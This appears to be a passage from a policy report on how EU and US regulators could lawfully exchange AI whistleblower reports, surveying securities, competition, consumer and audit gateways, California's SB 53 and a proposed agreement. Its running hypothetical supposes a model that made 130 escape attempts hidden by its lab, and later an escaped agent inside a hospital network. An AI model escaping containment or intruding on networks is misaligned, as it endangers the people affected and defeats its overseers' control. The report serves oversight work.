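A safety engineer in San Francisco who knows that her employer misled the AI Office is best protected if she reports to an American authority. American officials can lose their jobs or go to prison for disclosing a company's secrets without permission, so they can pass her information to Brussels only if there is a legal gateway, a provision that permits one authority to give confidential information to another. Regulators of securities, competition, consumer protection and auditing already have gateways across the Atlantic, though some allow much more sharing than others.

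### Securities: the IOSCO memorandum

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) brings together the regulators of the world's financial markets. In 2002 it adopted a memorandum under which a regulator investigating insider trading, for example, can ask a foreign regulator for evidence. About 130 regulators have signed it, including the SEC and national authorities across the EU. IOSCO makes signing a condition of full membership.

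A request can cover ownership information, transaction records, and banking and brokerage records, according to Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross-border market misconduct*. A regulator cannot withhold this information on the grounds of domestic bank secrecy. It may refuse a request on public-interest grounds, but not merely because the conduct would be lawful in its own country. Before joining, a regulator must show that its laws cover the main offences, such as insider trading and market manipulation, and let it collect evidence for other regulators.

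The memorandum isn't binding and creates no new powers, so each country has to give its regulator the necessary powers by statute. The US Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC use its subpoena power to help a foreign securities authority, even if the conduct under investigation breaks no American law. The authority that receives the evidence must keep it confidential and use it only for the agreed purposes. European regulators also needed a way to send personal data abroad under the GDPR, and in 2019 the European Data Protection Board approved a standard arrangement for this.

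Securities regulators often exchange information under the IOSCO memorandum. Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU* reports 56 exchanges in 2003 and 5,532 in 2021. One investigation can produce many requests, so the number of cases is probably much lower.

The original IOSCO memorandum predates much of the evidence investigators now want. In 2017 IOSCO approved an enhanced version, which adds telephone and internet records, audit papers and the power to make someone attend an interview, according to SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU*. Only 30 regulators had signed it by May 2025, counting the three newcomers reported in Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU* (2025). An investigation of a laboratory would depend heavily on internal messages and interviews, so the older memorandum would be a poor template.

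### How the SEC takes tips from abroad

The SEC can get evidence directly from informants abroad, without waiting for a foreign regulator to send it. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects if their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Informants can live anywhere, and people in well over 100 countries have sent tips. In September 2014 the SEC awarded more than $30 million to someone living abroad, its largest award up to then. It pays awards from a fund financed by the sanctions it collects, so it doesn't need help from the informant's government to pay them.

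Protecting the informant's job is much harder. Liu Meng-Lin, a Taiwanese compliance officer at Siemens' Chinese subsidiary, told his superiors that he suspected kickbacks in sales of medical equipment to North Korea and China. Siemens dismissed him. He then went to the SEC and sued Siemens in New York under Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation.

Liu lost his Dodd-Frank retaliation case against Siemens in August 2014. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the federal appeals court in New York found "absolutely nothing in the text" to suggest that Congress meant to regulate foreign workplaces, according to Orrick's *Second Circuit Holds Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Does Not Apply Extraterritorially* (2014). Siemens's New York share listing did not change the result. Liu also argued that the same law should protect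 informants abroad because the SEC rewards them there, but the court answered that protection did not follow from the rewards. Other courts had already ruled the same way, according to Crowell's *2nd Circuit Affirms Dodd-Frank Anti-Retaliation Provisions Don't Extend Beyond U.S.*

The SEC can pay an informant in Shanghai a large reward but can't get him his job back. The AI Office can't protect an engineer in San Francisco either, and it has no money to offer her. A European reward could make up for her lost salary and shares, but it could also hurt her, because a prosecutor or her former employer would describe a payment from a foreign regulator as the sale of trade secrets.

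Dodd-Frank also allows, but does not require, the SEC to share whistleblower tips, including information that identifies the whistleblower, with a "foreign law enforcement authority". Sharing must be necessary to protect investors, and the authority must promise to keep the information confidential. The term covers foreign authorities with power to investigate breaches of law, which arguably includes the AI Office.

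### Competition: why evidence waits for a waiver

The EU and the United States signed their first competition agreement in 1991. Each side notifies the other of cases that affect its interests and coordinates investigations where it can. Either side can also ask the other to act against anticompetitive conduct in the other's territory (positive comity). France challenged the agreement because the Commission had concluded it alone, and in 1994 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission lacked the power to do so. The Council, which represents the member states, approved it the following year. The AI Office could not sign a binding agreement with the United States by itself either.

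A second agreement, in 1998, set more detailed rules for positive comity. An authority that asks the other side to act should normally suspend its own investigation in the meantime, although the FTC notes that neither side gives up its right to start or resume a case. The agreement excludes mergers because their deadlines are too strict for one authority to wait for the other.

Positive comity has produced little. The only well-known formal request dates from 1997, when the US Justice Department asked the Commission to examine whether European airlines were favouring Amadeus, a booking system they owned, over its American rival Sabre. Air France agreed in 2000 to treat Sabre equally. Routine contact has mattered more. In the late 1990s the US and EU authorities notified each other of about 80 cases a year, and Tritell and Parisi, who both worked on international cooperation at the FTC, credit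 the 1991 agreement with bringing their policies closer together, especially on mergers and cartels.

Officials can discuss timing, markets and legal theories under these agreements, but usually not a company's confidential documents. Neither side has to disclose information if its own law prohibits it, according to the confidentiality clause reproduced by EU Monitor. EU law binds the Commission to professional secrecy, and several American statutes restrict what the FTC and the Justice Department may reveal. The company that supplied the documents can lift the restriction by signing a waiver.

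Companies often have good reasons to sign waivers that let authorities share their confidential evidence. Two merging firms that need approval from both Brussels and Washington don't want them to demand incompatible remedies. A cartel member that confesses in exchange for immunity wants immunity in every jurisdiction. After the Japanese company Yokohama exposed a cartel in marine hose, which carries oil between tankers and storage facilities, American, EU and British authorities acted together in May 2007. The Commission later fined five groups of companies a total of about €131 million. But even companies that confess are careful about who receives their statements, because American plaintiffs could demand them in civil lawsuits. Competition Policy International calls the authorities' promises of confidentiality critical to cartel enforcement.

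A laboratory might likewise sign a waiver to let one safety test satisfy both governments, but it would be very unlikely to sign one letting an American agency tell the AI Office about test results the laboratory had not reported.

Under a 1994 law, the Justice Department and the FTC can give evidence to a foreign competition authority without the company's consent, if the authority's government has signed a special agreement with the United States (U.S. Code, *Disclosure to foreign antitrust authority of antitrust evidence*). Another section of the U.S. Code lets them investigate on that authority's behalf. The U.S. Code's *Exception to certain disclosure restrictions* lifts several secrecy rules that would otherwise block the transfer.

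The European Commission (1994) said that the EU might later negotiate a more ambitious agreement covering confidential information. More than 30 years later, the EU has no such agreement with the United States, and Australia appears to be the only country that does. EU law doesn't rule out such an agreement, because one with Switzerland has allowed the exchange of confidential evidence without a waiver since 2014. But the United States, unlike Switzerland, imprisons managers for joining cartels and awards victims three times their losses, so European companies have more to fear from evidence being sent there.

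### Consumer protection: the US SAFE WEB Act

The US SAFE WEB Act lets the FTC share confidential files from its consumer cases with a foreign law enforcement agency without a waiver or a treaty, as long as the agency promises to protect the files and use them only for law enforcement. Congress passed the Act in 2006 because spammers and fraudsters were operating across borders, while secrecy rules largely kept the FTC from sharing its files with foreign agencies. The Act also lets the FTC demand documents from an American company for a foreign agency, even if the company has broken no American law.

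The foreign case must concern fraud, deception or conduct "substantially similar" to violations of the consumer laws the FTC enforces, and it cannot be a competition case. The Act's definition of a foreign agency includes law enforcement bodies of organisations made up of foreign states, so the European Commission should qualify.

By 2019 the FTC had answered more than 130 requests for information from over 30 foreign agencies and issued more than 115 demands for evidence on their behalf. It also used the Act to work with the Canadian and Australian privacy regulators after hackers published data on about 36 million users of Ashley Madison, a Canadian dating site for people seeking affairs. In 2016 the site's owner agreed to pay $1.6 million to the FTC and several American states.

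Congress has extended the Act twice, and it is in force until 30 September 2027. No further extension appears to have passed. If the Act lapses, the FTC will lose its special powers to share consumer files with foreign agencies and gather evidence for them.

In an AI case, the FTC could help most easily if the laboratory had deceived its customers. If, for example, the laboratory advertised a model as unable to leave a test environment although its own tests showed otherwise, the AI Office could argue that its case was substantially similar to an American deception case. That argument would be weaker if the laboratory had given a false answer to a regulator, because no consumer would have seen it. The FTC could still choose to refuse, and its chairman has warned American companies against weakening Americans' protections to satisfy European digital rules.

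### Auditors: inspections on foreign soil

Audit regulators have gone further by letting in foreign inspectors. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Many of those accounting firms are European. The PCAOB needs their working papers, which record what the auditors examined and why they approved the accounts.

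EU law lets national authorities send these papers abroad only if the Commission has declared the foreign authority adequate and the two authorities have agreed a working arrangement. That arrangement must include safeguards for personal data and an assurance that each side will help the other. The European Commission (2016) justified the transfers by citing the substantial public interest in independent oversight.

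The Commission first approved the American audit authorities in 2010. By 2013 the PCAOB had protocols for joint inspections with Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, France and Finland, according to Accounting Today's *European Commission Extends PCAOB Cooperation Pact*. The PCAOB says it regularly conducts inspections with the local regulator. Agence Europe's *Extension of equivalence and adequacy granted to US statutory audit authorities* reports that the current approval runs to the end of July 2028.

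A Dutch case is close to the engineer's. In April 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, its largest fine so far, because hundreds of staff had shared answers to training tests over five years. The firm had told investigators that it knew nothing of the cheating before a whistleblower's report in 2022, although members of its boards had taken part. The PCAOB worked with the Dutch regulator and didn't need a Dutch court to collect the money, because the firm agreed to pay and needed its PCAOB registration to keep auditing companies listed in America.

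The arrangement depends on the PCAOB's survival. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed abolishing it and moving its work to the SEC. Panos Prodromides, who chaired the committee of EU audit regulators, wrote that none of the regulators' agreements with the PCAOB would pass to the SEC and that the Commission might withdraw its approval, according to Thomson Reuters' *European audit regulators warn eliminating PCAOB will have adverse consequences*. The Senate dropped the proposal that summer. If it had passed, inspectors might have had to stop exchanging papers while lawyers negotiated new agreements for largely the same work.

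### Asking an American court: section 1782

If no American agency is willing to help, a foreign authority can ask an American court for evidence under section 1782, the statute that AMD used against Intel. The statute covers testimony and documents for use in a foreign or international tribunal. Cavanagh (2021) found that requests quadrupled between 2005 and 2017 and that judges were generally accommodating.

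AMD had complained to the Commission about Intel and wanted the Commission to see documents that Intel had handed over in an American lawsuit with Intergraph. The Commission declined to ask for them, so AMD asked a federal court in California to order Intel to produce them.

In June 2004 the Supreme Court ruled for AMD by seven votes to one (Singer, 2004, *Supreme Court Orders Intel Documents Released*). It held that the Commission counts as a tribunal when it decides whether a company has broken competition law. AMD could make the request because EU law let it submit evidence and challenge a decision to drop the complaint. The Commission did not need to have opened formal proceedings, as long as a decision was within reasonable contemplation. AMD also did not have to show that it could have obtained the documents under EU law.

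But section 1782 permits, rather than requires, a judge to help. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether the foreign authority can get the evidence itself, whether it wants American help, and whether the request is too intrusive or an attempt to evade foreign limits on gathering evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice had taken a similar position in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Affirmance*.

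At the hearing recorded in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Intel Corporation v. Advanced Micro Devices, Inc* (2004), the Commission's lawyer, Carter Phillips, explained why it did not want AMD's help. The Commission feared that confidential information would leak and that private companies would use the Commission as what Phillips called a "pawn", filing complaints in Brussels just to obtain a rival's documents in America. It would have to read whatever arrived, and it could not follow litigation before hundreds of American judges to protect its interests.

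The Commission lost the argument, but on 4 October 2004 Judge James Ware refused AMD's request, as the Commission had wanted. The Commission's lack of interest in the documents weighed heavily in his decision, according to The Register (2004). The Commission gathered its own evidence instead, partly by searching Intel's European offices.

The Supreme Court's reasoning should extend to the AI Act, since the Commission also decides whether a provider has broken that law, and the EU courts can review its decision. In 2022, *ZF Automotive v. Luxshare* limited section 1782 to bodies that exercise governmental authority, as the Commission does. A request from the Commission itself would also avoid the problem that defeated AMD's request.

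Phillips told the justices that the Commission didn't regard section 1782 as available to it and would go to the FTC or the Justice Department if it needed help. That made sense in competition law, where both agencies had worked with the Commission for years. The AI Office has no such partner, so the Commission has more reason to ask US courts for evidence than it did in 2004.

The Commission would have trouble using Section 1782 against a laboratory under investigation, because a judge would want to know why it wasn't enough to send the laboratory a request for information and fine it for an incomplete answer, as the Commission can already do. Section 1782 looks more useful against people whom the AI Act doesn't let the Commission question, such as a former employee or an outside firm that ran the laboratory's tests. The laboratory would object that the Commission was asking an American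 judge for a power to compel interviews that EU lawmakers had withheld in cases about models.

A court order could help the engineer, because her employer would struggle to sue her for testimony a federal judge had ordered. But the Commission would first have to name her in its application, and her employer would probably find out. The US government could also ask the judge to refuse the application, and the judge may take its view into account.

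### Similar offences and a counterpart for AI

Securities regulators can cooperate easily because nearly every country with a stock exchange bans insider trading and has an authority that can investigate it. Rules on frontier AI are much newer, but they overlap more than one would expect from the political argument. Like the AI Act, California's SB 53 requires reports of certain incidents and prohibits some false statements. Both laws cover the biggest laboratories, although SB 53's threshold for training computation is ten times higher than the AI Act's.

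EU and US rules overlap less on safety itself. The AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, whereas California's SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety plans. US federal law has no general equivalent to either. An agreement limited to incidents and false statements would therefore be easier to write than one covering all of a provider's duties.

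Finding the American counterpart is harder. Several authorities could do part of the job:

| US authority | What it could investigate | Main limitation as a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A model's capabilities and safeguards | Relies on voluntary agreements; cannot demand documents or impose fines |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Exports of models and controlled technology | Works for US national security, so it may block access that the AI Office wants |
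| FTC | Deception of consumers | The AI Office's case must be similar to a consumer case |
| SEC | Deception of investors | Has little interest in a safety failure that doesn't affect investors |
| California's Attorney General | Breaches of SB 53 | Cannot use the federal agencies' gateways |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, is the AI Office's natural partner for testing. The two could run joint evaluations, much as audit regulators inspect firms together. The laboratory would have to agree, and joint tests would not reveal what it left out of an earlier answer. California's Attorney General is the closest match for investigating that omission, because that office enforces SB 53 and receives reports from laboratory employees.

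Several features of these arrangements could carry over to AI even without an exact American counterpart. IOSCO's rule that an authority can't refuse a request merely because the conduct is legal at home would help, since American and European AI duties will probably never match. The SAFE WEB Act shows that Congress can let an agency collect evidence for foreign regulators without a treaty. The AI Act already allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign authorities under a suitable confidentiality arrangement, so most of the legal changes still needed are in the United States.

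An AI agreement should also provide for a successor if either authority disappears. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission. An agreement that named only the Safety Institute might have needed renegotiating after less than two years.

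## What sharing whistleblower reports between EU and US authorities would require

Suppose the engineer in San Francisco has told the AI Office about the manager's message and the 130 escape attempts that her employer left out. The AI Office wants California's Attorney General to know too. The Attorney General enforces SB 53 and can subpoena the original records and question the manager under oath, which the Commission cannot do in a case about a model.

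### From Brussels to California

The first obstacle is Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires the Commission to keep the information it obtains confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Under paragraph 5, in the text published by the Council of the EU, the Commission may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators where necessary, but only after concluding a confidentiality arrangement with them that guarantees adequate protection. No such arrangement on AI appears to exist with an American authority.

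The word "arrangement" suggests something less formal than a treaty, perhaps an exchange of letters between two authorities, but the Commission would probably still need the Council's approval. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding document with Switzerland because the Council had not approved it. An arrangement on enforcement against American laboratories would be at least as sensitive as that document.

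Paragraph 5 also covers only "regulatory authorities". California's Attorney General should qualify, since the paragraph doesn't require the authority to be national. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) may not qualify, because it doesn't regulate anyone.

Paragraph 4 preserves only the Commission's existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". If it allowed the Commission to send confidential files abroad without an arrangement, paragraph 5 would have no purpose.

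The next obstacle is the engineer's identity. Article 16 of the EU Whistleblower Directive, reproduced in *Provisions Applicable to Internal and External Reporting*, requires an authority to get her explicit consent before revealing who she is to anyone outside the authorised staff. The rule also covers any detail that could identify her indirectly, so deleting her name would not be enough if the date of the summer tests still pointed to her. The Directive binds member states, not the Commission, but according to AIWI, the Commission's AI Office has voluntarily accepted the same standard.

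Article 16 allows disclosure without consent when EU or national law requires it for an investigation by national authorities or for court proceedings. A California subpoena would not meet that condition. EU data-protection law also forbids the Commission from obeying a foreign order for personal data unless an international agreement supports the order.

The European Central Bank (ECB) already asks people who report misconduct at a bank whether it may share their personal data with the national supervisor. Even when they accept the waiver in the online form, the ECB forwards the data only if the supervisor explains why it needs them and the ECB finds the reasons relevant and proportionate. The waiver covers no other recipient. The AI Office could offer the engineer a similar waiver that named California's Attorney General. It already asks for consent before it refers an ordinary complaint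 elsewhere, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*.

The whistleblower's consent would not settle whether the AI Office could share her report with US authorities, because data-protection law sets a separate test for sending personal data outside the EU. The GDPR accepts explicit consent to such a transfer if the person has been told about the risks. Regulation 2018/1725, which applies to the EU's own institutions, rules out relying on consent when an institution is exercising public powers, as the AI Office does in an investigation. The file also names the manager, who is unlikely to consent.

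The 2023 adequacy decision for the United States covers American companies that join a certification scheme, not government agencies. The EDPS, the data-protection supervisor for EU institutions, explains that without an adequacy decision, an EU institution needs appropriate safeguards to transfer personal data. Two public authorities can provide these safeguards through a binding agreement, or through an administrative arrangement that the EDPS authorises. In 2019 the EDPS authorised such an arrangement for ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, to exchange data with regulators abroad, and the AI Office could apply for the same authorisation.

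Until then, the AI Office could rely only on an exception for important reasons of public interest, which might justify one urgent transfer but probably not regular ones. According to European guidelines published by LfD Niedersachsen, the data-protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony, transfers under such exceptions increase the risk to the people concerned, because nothing guarantees that the data will be protected after they arrive.

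American disclosure law would apply to a file that the AI Office shared with California's Attorney General. Californians can request state records, and SB 53 exempts reports that employees make under it, but a letter from the AI Office isn't obviously such a report. If it isn't, the Attorney General would have to rely on a more general exemption for investigation files.

The FTC could better protect a shared whistleblower report from public records requests, because its statute lets it withhold material that a foreign agency supplied in confidence. It can't withhold that material from Congress, though, and the House Judiciary Committee has already published the European Commission's confidential decision against X.

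A much simpler way to get the facts to California is for the AI Office to use its encrypted inbox to suggest that the engineer herself report to the Attorney General. No EU official would then transfer anything, and SB 53 would protect her report if it met the law's conditions. She may not have a copy of the company's misleading answer to the Commission, but the Attorney General can subpoena the company for it. The AI Office should tell her to see an American lawyer first, because a second report gives her employer another chance to identify her.

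### From California to Brussels

Suppose the engineer follows her lawyer's advice and goes to California's Attorney General first. SB 53 lets the Attorney General share her report with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but the list doesn't include foreign authorities. Even when sharing with American recipients, the Attorney General must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, so a court would probably not read the list as allowing disclosure to EU authorities.

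Records that the Attorney General obtains by subpoena come under a different statute. Investigators commit a misdemeanour if they reveal a company's private records, but they may give evidence of unlawful activity to a government agency that enforces related laws and agrees to keep the evidence confidential. The statute doesn't expressly require the agency to be American. The Attorney General may therefore have a better legal basis for sending EU authorities the company's test logs than for sending them the engineer's letter. No court appears to have considered this.

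California's Office of Emergency Services holds information that the Commission also wants. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents happened and where these affected the EU. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to the California office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Comparing those reports with the companies' answers would show whether a company had told the two governments different things.

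The emergency office can share reports only with the same restricted list of recipients, and the public summaries it must produce from January 2027 will be anonymised. But the Commission can ask the company for copies of its Californian reports under Article 91 if it needs them to assess compliance. A company that altered or withheld a report would risk a fine from the Commission and, if California compared records with the Commission, action by the state.

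The FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission already have legal powers to share information with foreign authorities in cases about deceived consumers or investors, but CAISI has no such power for the company secrets it sees while testing. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose these secrets unless another law authorises it, so CAISI would normally need the laboratory's permission.

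The Privacy Act of 1974 adds some protection for the engineer's identity. A federal agency that keeps her report in a file under her name generally needs her written consent to send it abroad, unless it has published a "routine use" that covers such transfers. The Act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, so it doesn't cover an engineer on an H-1B visa.

A company can get access to the Commission's file after preliminary findings, so it may see evidence that the Commission has received. The Commission can normally keep its correspondence with other authorities out of the accessible file, but it can't base a fine on a document that the company has had no chance to answer. The Commission would therefore do better to treat a whistleblower's report as a lead, demand the relevant test records from the company, and build the case on those.

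### Possible American partners

| Authority | What it could do with a report from Brussels | What it could send to Brussels |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Repeat the tests, if the laboratory agrees | Methods and general findings; company secrets with the laboratory's permission |
| FTC | Demand records, if the company may have deceived consumers | Confidential evidence in a consumer case, until the current law expires in September 2027 |
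| California's Attorney General | Investigate under SB 53 and seek up to $1 million per violation | Possibly subpoenaed records; probably not the employee's report |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Review it as a possible safety incident; no power to fine | Its public summaries |
| New York's Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | Supervise and enforce the state's frontier AI law from January 2027 | No express gateway for AI cases known |

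New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, so New York may learn of some incidents long before California does. The state's financial regulator, which houses its new AI office, also has experience with foreign authorities, having signed a memorandum on financial technology with France's banking supervisor in 2020. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Illinois has a frontier safety law as well. Before choosing Illinois as a partner, the EU AI Office would have to check whether state law lets Illinois authorities send confidential records abroad.

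The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, could give the AI Office a better federal partner. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess laboratories, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". The under secretary's office would resemble the AI Office much more than CAISI does. But the Commerce Department also runs export controls, so the AI Office would be sending evidence about a model to the department that could then stop Europeans from testing it.

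### How far a state can go

The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires Congress's consent for any "agreement or compact" with a foreign power. Read literally, the second rule would cover even a modest memorandum between California and the EU. The Supreme Court has read it more narrowly since *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), which said states need consent only for agreements that could increase their political power at the federal government's expense. That case concerned two states, so its application to foreign governments is less settled.

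In the closest modern case, the first Trump administration sued California in 2019 over the state's agreement with Quebec to link their markets in emissions permits. A federal judge in Sacramento ruled for California in 2020, finding that the agreement was neither a treaty nor a compact that needed Congress's consent. Exchanging evidence case by case looks less ambitious than linking carbon markets.

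California would still have to avoid conflict with federal foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that forced insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. It held that the law interfered with the president's policy of settling Holocaust-era insurance claims through diplomacy. The Trump administration could argue that California was similarly undermining its opposition to EU fines on American companies. The state would have a stronger case if it enforced its own law, kept the right to refuse any request and made no promise to help the Commission collect fines.

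The federal government could also override the law that California enforces. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't override a state law, but Congress can. The draft from which the FRONTIER Act came would override state rules on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. According to Saxena, the office of Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two authors, said that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

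That could eventually make cooperation easier, since Brussels would need one agreement instead of three. The draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June also included incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The danger for the engineer would be a law that cancelled SB 53 before any federal office was ready to receive her report.

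### What exists already

The EU and the United States have discussed AI for years without creating a way to exchange case files. In 2024 their Trade and Technology Council set up a dialogue on testing methods between the AI Office and CAISI's predecessor. Both sides also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Christoph describes as developing shared approaches to evaluation and documentation. If the network agreed on how to count an escape attempt, the 130 attempts in the engineer's report would mean the same thing in Brussels and Washington, but neither side would be authorised to send the other her report.

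ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, signed a working arrangement with its American counterpart, CISA, in 2023. The arrangement supports exchanges about threats and good practice, so it is more useful for sharing a warning about a new kind of attack than a complaint about a company's honesty. The older EU-US "umbrella agreement" protects personal data exchanged in criminal investigations, but it doesn't itself authorise transfers, and an AI Act investigation is administrative rather than criminal.

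In 2024, California's privacy agency and France's data-protection authority signed a declaration on joint research and sharing good practice. The declaration shows that a Californian agency can work with a European regulator without waiting for the federal government, but it doesn't provide a way to share confidential evidence about AI models. California does not appear to have any such agreement with the EU itself.

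In their September 2026 White House accord with President Trump, six American companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The promises are voluntary, and their reported terms don't provide for sharing evidence with a foreign regulator. An auditor's report could still be useful to the EU's AI Office, but the Office would have to get it from the company.

Leaders of 21 countries and the Commission have called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations but acknowledged that Washington opposes international rules (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has said that working with Congress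 offers a chance to discuss global AI governance, but that it would take time. Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029.

### What an agreement should contain

No government appears to have published a draft agreement on sharing AI whistleblower reports. The terms below, unless attributed to a named author, are inferred from the legal obstacles and from arrangements in other fields.

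The agreement should let evidence pass in both directions, name the authorities that may send and receive it, and cover both false statements and safety incidents. Like the IOSCO memorandum, it should not require the conduct to be illegal in both jurisdictions. Each side would need the right to refuse a request, with a short written reason.

The sending authority should ask the engineer separately for each recipient whether it may share her identity, and explain what could happen if that recipient learned who she was. If she refuses, the authority could send a broader lead that doesn't single out the summer tests. Before the authority sends the text, an official who doesn't know her name should try to identify her from it. She should read it too, because officials often can't judge which detail will give someone away.

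An agreement to share whistleblower reports should allow the receiving authority to use a report only to investigate the laboratory, and require it to ask the sending authority before passing the report on. It should also bar the recipient from using the report against the whistleblower. Otherwise, the AI Office could give American prosecutors evidence that she had sent it trade secrets. A federal agreement could bind the Justice Department, but California can't promise immunity from federal prosecution.

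SB 53 should list the AI Office among the authorities to which employees may report, so that they are protected when they report to a foreign regulator. California could make this change on its own, but it would help only the few employees the law covers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The state could extend the protection to anyone who learns of a serious danger through work at a laboratory.

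Congress would have to change federal law. Its pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and Senator Grassley tried to fast-track it in late September, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that Congress should expand the current proposals. They point out that laws protecting only reports of illegality didn't help laboratory employees who feared risks that weren't yet illegal. To cover reports to EU authorities, Congress would also need to add approved foreign regulators to the bill and to the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets.

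The authorities should exchange descriptions of technical material first, and files only when a description isn't enough. If transcripts contain working attack code, an official from the other authority could inspect them on a secure computer at the authority that holds them. This would reduce the number of copies, but the rule on deemed exports could still require a licence. Article 78 already requires the Commission to secure the data it obtains and delete them when it no longer needs them.

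Urgent dangers need a faster route. Suppose the engineer's report shows that an escaped agent is still inside a hospital's network in Ohio. The AI Office should not wait a week for her to open the inbox. It could immediately tell CISA which network is at risk and how to recognise the intruder, without revealing who reported it or how the laboratory built the model. Article 78 already leaves room for disclosing trade secrets where EU law permits it to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. An agreement should explicitly authorise such warnings, name an official who can be reached at any hour, and require a written record afterwards. If a warning could reveal her identity, two senior officials should first have to agree that lives are at risk, and they should have to tell her as soon as it is safe.

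### Who would have to act

| Change | EU alone | California alone | Needs a federal statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask reporters for consent to share with a named US authority | Yes | | |
| Suggest that a reporter contact the Attorney General herself | Yes | | |
| Demand copies of incident reports sent to California | Yes | | |
| Authorise the AI Office to send confidential files | Yes, but it needs a partner to sign | | |
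| Authorise the Attorney General to send employee reports | | Yes | |
| Protect Californian employees who report to Brussels | | Yes, under state law | For protection across the country |
| Extend federal trade-secret immunity to such reports | | | Yes |
| Let CAISI disclose company secrets without permission | | | Yes |
| Keep the FTC's gateway open after September 2027 | | | Yes |

The White House could take some steps without Congress, such as letting CAISI run joint tests with the AI Office or adding a routine use under the Privacy Act, but a later president could reverse them just as easily.

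The EU can also reduce how much it relies on information from US authorities. In November, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check providers' claims, including their evaluation results, according to Uuk. If the AI Office could repeat the escape test itself, it would not need California to report the model's problem, but it would still need someone inside the company to reveal that a manager had deliberately hidden the old result.

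### Objections

The laboratories' main worry would be their trade secrets. A test record may reveal how a model works and how to attack it, and each authority that receives a copy could leak it through its officials or computers. An American company may also suspect that its secrets will help Mistral, a French competitor. These concerns are good reasons to keep weights and source code out of the ordinary gateway, but weak reasons to stop two authorities from comparing how many tests a company reported to each.

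The Commission can fine an AI model provider that withholds requested documents, so Oxford Law Blogs (2025) overstates the problem, at least for AI models, when it claims that companies can obstruct oversight under the AI Act merely by calling something a trade secret. But a company might well claim trade secrecy to delay a transfer of documents to US authorities. In *AKZO* (1986), the Court of Justice held that the Commission must let a company go to court before giving the company's secrets to a complainant. If the same rule applied to foreign regulators, the AI Office would have to warn the laboratory before sending its documents to California, which could ruin a confidential investigation. An agreement should settle this point, perhaps by letting a judge review the transfer without notifying the company.

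Exposure is the greater danger for the engineer. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a planned product. The company blamed unrelated misconduct, which she denies. They argue that almost nobody can prove whether such a dismissal is retaliation. A right to compensation does little for someone who can't prove why she lost her job, so keeping the engineer's name secret matters more than improving the remedies. If she doesn't want the EU to share her report, the AI Office can still investigate by itself.

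Both governments could also use shared reports for political purposes. After its dispute with Anthropic over military use, the Trump administration might use evidence from the EU against a company it disliked, whether or not the model was dangerous. It could also protect a company it favoured by warning the company's managers that the AI Office had a source. American officials worry that the EU would use evidence gathered in California to impose a fine that they consider extortion.

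Limits on use would not stop a government that was willing to break them. The AI Office could protect itself by starting with California and sending leads without names or files. Both sides could publish how many requests they had made and refused, so that outsiders could see whether one side was requesting information without providing any. If a lead reached the company, the AI Office could stop sharing before it had sent a whole file. This would not protect the employee behind that lead, so the first leads should involve information that many people had access to.
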